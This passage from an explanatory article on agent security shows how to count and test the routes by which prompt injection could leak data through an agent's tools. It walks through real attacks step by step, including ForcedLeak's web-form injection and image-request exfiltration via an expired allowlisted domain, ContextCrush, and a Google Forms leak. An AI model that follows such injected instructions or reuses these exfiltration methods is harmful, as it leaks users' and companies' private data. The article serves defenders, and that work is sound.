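The total depends on the marks, and some are easy to get wrong. The reviewer left the first column blank for files, assuming that only employees can add them. If customers can upload documents, the count becomes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. Tools that send data out can also be hard to recognise. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes an attack called ContextCrush, in which hidden instructions told a programming agent to copy local files into a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's list of problems. A reviewer could easily assume that a tool for creating issues only does harmless record-keeping.

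Counting the paths gives the reviewer a list to test. The total isn't a probability, and a bundle with 36 paths isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with 24, because a single path from a public web form to the whole customer database could matter more than all the paths that leak meeting times.

Some of the 36 paths may not work. A share link exposes a file, and this bundle has no tool for creating files. Nine paths take data from mail, the calendar or a customer record and end in a share link, so they work only if the agent can write the data into the link's name or an accompanying message. But the agent may be able to share a file without reading it first, which would give an outsider a shorter path than those counted.

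The tool for updating customer records has no marks, but an outsider could still use it to do damage. For example, an email might tell the agent to change a customer's delivery address. The reviewer should list such changes separately. Three sources of outsider-written text and one tool that changes records create three more paths, none of which needs private data or a way to send it out. If customers can view their own records on a website, the update tool can also send data out and needs a mark in the third column.

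### A web form and an expired web address

Customer records are marked as outsider-written because they can contain text from outsiders, even though employees usually think of the customer database as their own. In 2025, the security company Noma Security demonstrated an attack called ForcedLeak against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The attack used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that saves prospective customers' answers to web forms in the customer database.

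The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack in five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the "Description" field.
2. An employee later asks Agentforce to process the new enquiry, using an ordinary request.
3. The agent follows the employee's request and the attacker's instructions.
4. It searches the customer database for sensitive information about prospective customers.
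5. It sends the data to a web address that the attacker controls, by way of an image.

Loading an image can leak data because it sends a request to the server that stores the image, and that request can include other text. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, Noma instructed the agent to collect email addresses and add them to such a request.

Salesforce let its pages load content only from a list of approved addresses, and this restriction should have blocked the request. But a domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* gives 8 September as the date enforcement began. Neither The Hacker News nor SecurityWeek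 names a victim.

The attacker in ForcedLeak didn't need a tool for sending mail or sharing files, so a reviewer who listed only the connectors' tools would have missed how the data got out. If the sales employee's chat window can load images from outside addresses, it belongs in the third column, and the bundle has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 paths before anyone adds a tool.

According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company began requiring a person's confirmation for some standard agent actions in August 2025 to reduce the risk of prompt injection. These actions include updating a contact, creating a support case and resetting a password. The confirmations probably wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak either, because none of its five steps involves the agent changing a record.

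### Testing a path

OpenAI recommends tests in which otherwise useful material contains harmful instructions. It also tells companies to follow the path as far as the affected system, to see whether the controls there work. For the sales bundle, a test could go as follows:

1. The reviewer sets up test accounts with invented customers and puts a unique phrase in a confidential price list.
2. From an outside account, the reviewer sends an ordinary enquiry that also contains an instruction to include the price list in the reply.
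3. The reviewer asks the agent to answer the morning's enquiries, with the approval settings that employees actually use.
4. The reviewer checks whether the phrase has reached the outside account. If it hasn't, the logs should show which control stopped it.

An agent may behave differently each time, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that a path is safe. After ten clean runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as 26%, because an attack that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. After 100 clean runs, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Testing all 36 paths that thoroughly would take 3,600 runs, so a company would do better to start with the paths that could expose the most.

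Real attackers also change their wording when an attempt fails. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes attacks on 12 published defences that the researchers kept adjusting in response to the results (summarised in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had found attack success rates near zero. A company that reuses the same planted email for every test therefore learns mainly that this email doesn't work. Removing a tool gives much firmer assurance, because no wording can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have.

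### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this into a rule for designing agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state, which means altering data or settings, or communicate externally.

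An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate without a person's approval or another reliable check. Removing one of the properties makes one of the three numbers zero, so the path count, which is their product, is also zero.

The sales bundle has all three properties. The company could remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't handle enquiries from new customers. Removing B would limit the agent to general replies. Removing C is probably the best choice for this team, with the agent reading the enquiry and the customer's record, then leaving a draft for the employee to check and send.

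Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, the sales agent could research a prospective customer on the web, then lose its outward tools for the rest of the session before it opens the customer database. The agent would still have read untrustworthy text, but it would have no way to send the records out.

Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes, which his trifecta leaves out. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment.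 Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes B easier to misjudge. Suppose an agent reads enquiries and can write to the customer database but not read from it. By his definition, the agent has all three properties, because the database is a sensitive system. A company that took B to mean only private data would count only two properties and let the agent run unattended.

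Under the rule, quite different protections also count as equivalent. Meta says following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", yet accepts a person's approval as one way to follow it. How well approval works depends on the person's attention, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes and suits some useful agents poorly, such as background processes where approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

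### Five ways to reduce the risk

The sales team would probably refuse a bundle that dropped its main functions to follow the rule. The table compares five less drastic measures, each considered separately.

| Measure | Effect on the 36 paths | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the invitation tool | 24 remain | Employees send invitations themselves | Another bundle supplies the same tool |
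| Split the tools between two agents | 10 remain | Employees carry information between the agents | The agents can call on each other |
| Require approval for every outward tool | No path runs unattended if the approvals are effective | An interruption for each message, invitation and link | Employees approve without reading |
| Limit destinations | All remain, but they lead only to permitted addresses | Someone has to maintain the list | An outsider can receive data at a permitted address |
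| Review again after updates | Existing paths remain, but new ones wait for a reviewer | Staff time and later access to new features | A change takes effect without notice |

Removing the invitation tool reduces the count to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. Removing the tool that reads customer records instead would reduce it more, to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, because that tool has marks in two columns, but it would also remove much of the reason for buying the bundle. The sensible tools to remove first are the ones the team rarely uses.

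The figure of ten for two agents assumes that one gets the mail and calendar tools and the other the tools for records and files. The first has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and the second 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. This is a large reduction, but using a customer's record to answer an enquiry now takes both agents. If the employee pastes an email into the second agent to save time, she may also paste in an attacker's instructions. The ServiceNow case also showed that separate agents give little protection if the platform lets one delegate to the other.

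Approval has to cover every outward tool. If the company requires it for mail and invitations but not for share links, 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 paths can still run without approval. OpenAI adds that approving a message doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records or prevent a leak through another permitted route.

Destination limits work better for web requests than for sales mail, because a company can list the websites its agent needs but not the customers who haven't written yet. Allowing replies only to the original sender doesn't help either, because the sender may be the attacker.

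A permitted address can also be unsafe without having expired. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email application that allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same address and saves data sent to it in a web request, so an attacker could collect the contents of a user's inbox in their own form. Superhuman fixed the problem. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives docs.google.com as its example of an address an administrator might trust. The attack may not work in Agentforce Coworker, but a company that follows the example should test for it.

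### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also breaks down the results of the test mentioned earlier, in which participants refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

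Using both protections together would hardly have improved the result. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the participants refused only six of those. A company that required both the check and a person's approval would still have missed 110.

Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and it tested programming commands in an environment set up for the study. An employee may well read an email more carefully when it goes out under her own name. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of preference, but they suggest that people scrutinise a request when it describes the work as a whole.

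OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For the sales bundle, a useful prompt might show that the agent is about to send figures from the discount schedule to an address that isn't in the customer database. Such prompts would also need to be rare. If the company can't make them both informative and rare, it should count the paths as unattended, even though a person technically approves each message.

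### Who reviews the pairs

The sales bundle has only eight tools, so one person can think through its combinations. A larger installation is harder to manage. Five connectors with eight tools each provide 40 tools, which form 780 pairs, counting each pair once (40 × 39 / 2). Each connector has 28 internal pairs, or 140 across all five. The other 640 pairs join tools from different connectors.

The manager of the mail system is responsible for mail and the database administrator for customer records, but neither has an obvious duty to examine what an agent could do with both. OpenAI tells companies to record an owner for each capability, which doesn't settle who is responsible for the 640 pairs. It also tells them to name an accountable owner for each agent they deploy, and that person is a better choice to take responsibility for the pairs.

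The agent's owner can avoid examining every pair by asking the people responsible for each connector four questions about each of its tools: does it read text written by outsiders, does it read private data, can it send data out, and can it make a harmful change? The owner can then combine the 160 answers as in the sales example. The method works only if the answers are right, so the database administrator has to know that the marketing team's web form feeds into the customer records.

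When an employee installs a bundle for herself, she becomes the agent's owner in practice. She probably won't ask four departments about their tools, so an administrator has to review the bundle's combinations before making it available.

### Official guidance and a vendor's figures

OpenAI's guide refers to several outside frameworks. It cites *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* and an entry called "Excessive Agency" from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. It also cites *Zero Trust Architecture* and the AI Agent Standards Initiative, both from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an analysis by CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards. The analysis summarises views on agent security submitted in response to a request for information, and doesn't set requirements. OpenAI says many of these frameworks are still being extended to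 agents, so a company reviewing a bundle now will have to work out some of the method itself.

Under a zero-trust approach, services check every access request, even those from inside the company's network. This helps against an intruder without valid credentials, but it helps much less with the 36 paths, because the employee is entitled to make each request.

Noma's framework builds on OWASP's "Excessive Agency" entry. As Help Net Security describes it, Noma asks companies to limit an agent's capabilities, autonomy and permissions, because the dangers multiply when all three are high. Noma considers broad capabilities manageable when the agent has almost no autonomy, since a person catches the bad action in time, but Anthropic's test suggests that this is too optimistic.

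Noma also analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, and found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. The sales example is similar, with three connectors that have an outward tool, two of which (mail and calendar) meet all three conditions by themselves. But Noma sells a security platform for AI agents, and its figure covers only servers that can communicate externally. The figure doesn't show that any of these servers is faulty, because an ordinary mail connector would be among them.

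### When to repeat the review

OpenAI advises companies to treat a meaningful change in a connector's actions as a security matter, and to keep new actions off until the appropriate owner has reviewed them. Suppose an update adds a fourth outward tool to the original eight, such as one that posts to a customer's chat channel. The bundle now has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 paths. If nothing else has changed, the reviewer can concentrate on the 12 new ones.

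A new reading tool can add even more paths. If the update instead lets the agent read chat messages from customers, the tool gets a mark in both reading columns, and the count becomes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. A company that automatically accepts new read actions, as ChatGPT's settings allow, would get 24 more paths without reviewing any of them.

Noma considers skills less exposed to harmful updates than MCP servers, because skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, while some MCP servers fetch their newest version whenever an agent loads them. The difference is smaller for skills in a marketplace that ChatGPT checks for changes every day. A company can keep an MCP server at the version it reviewed, but it then has to install security fixes itself.

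Other changes leave the bundle's files and version number untouched. The employee may install a second bundle with its own way to send data out, or the marketing team may add a web form that writes to the customer database. A vendor can also change how often a person sees the agent's actions, as Anthropic did when it made automatic approval the default for new sessions on Team plans. A company that had relied on manual approval would then need to review its bundles again.

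OpenAI recommends that companies also keep a way to disable a capability in an emergency, and practise using it before they give an agent broad autonomy. Disabling only the send-mail tool would leave 24 of the original 36 paths, because the agent could still send invitations and create share links. Whoever responds to an incident therefore needs the table of tools as well as the name of the tool used to leak the data.

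The list of permitted web addresses needs its own review schedule. ForcedLeak became possible when a domain on Salesforce's list expired, without any update to an agent. A company can check when the listed domains it owns are due for renewal, but for those owned by other companies, it can only check periodically that they still belong to the same organisation.
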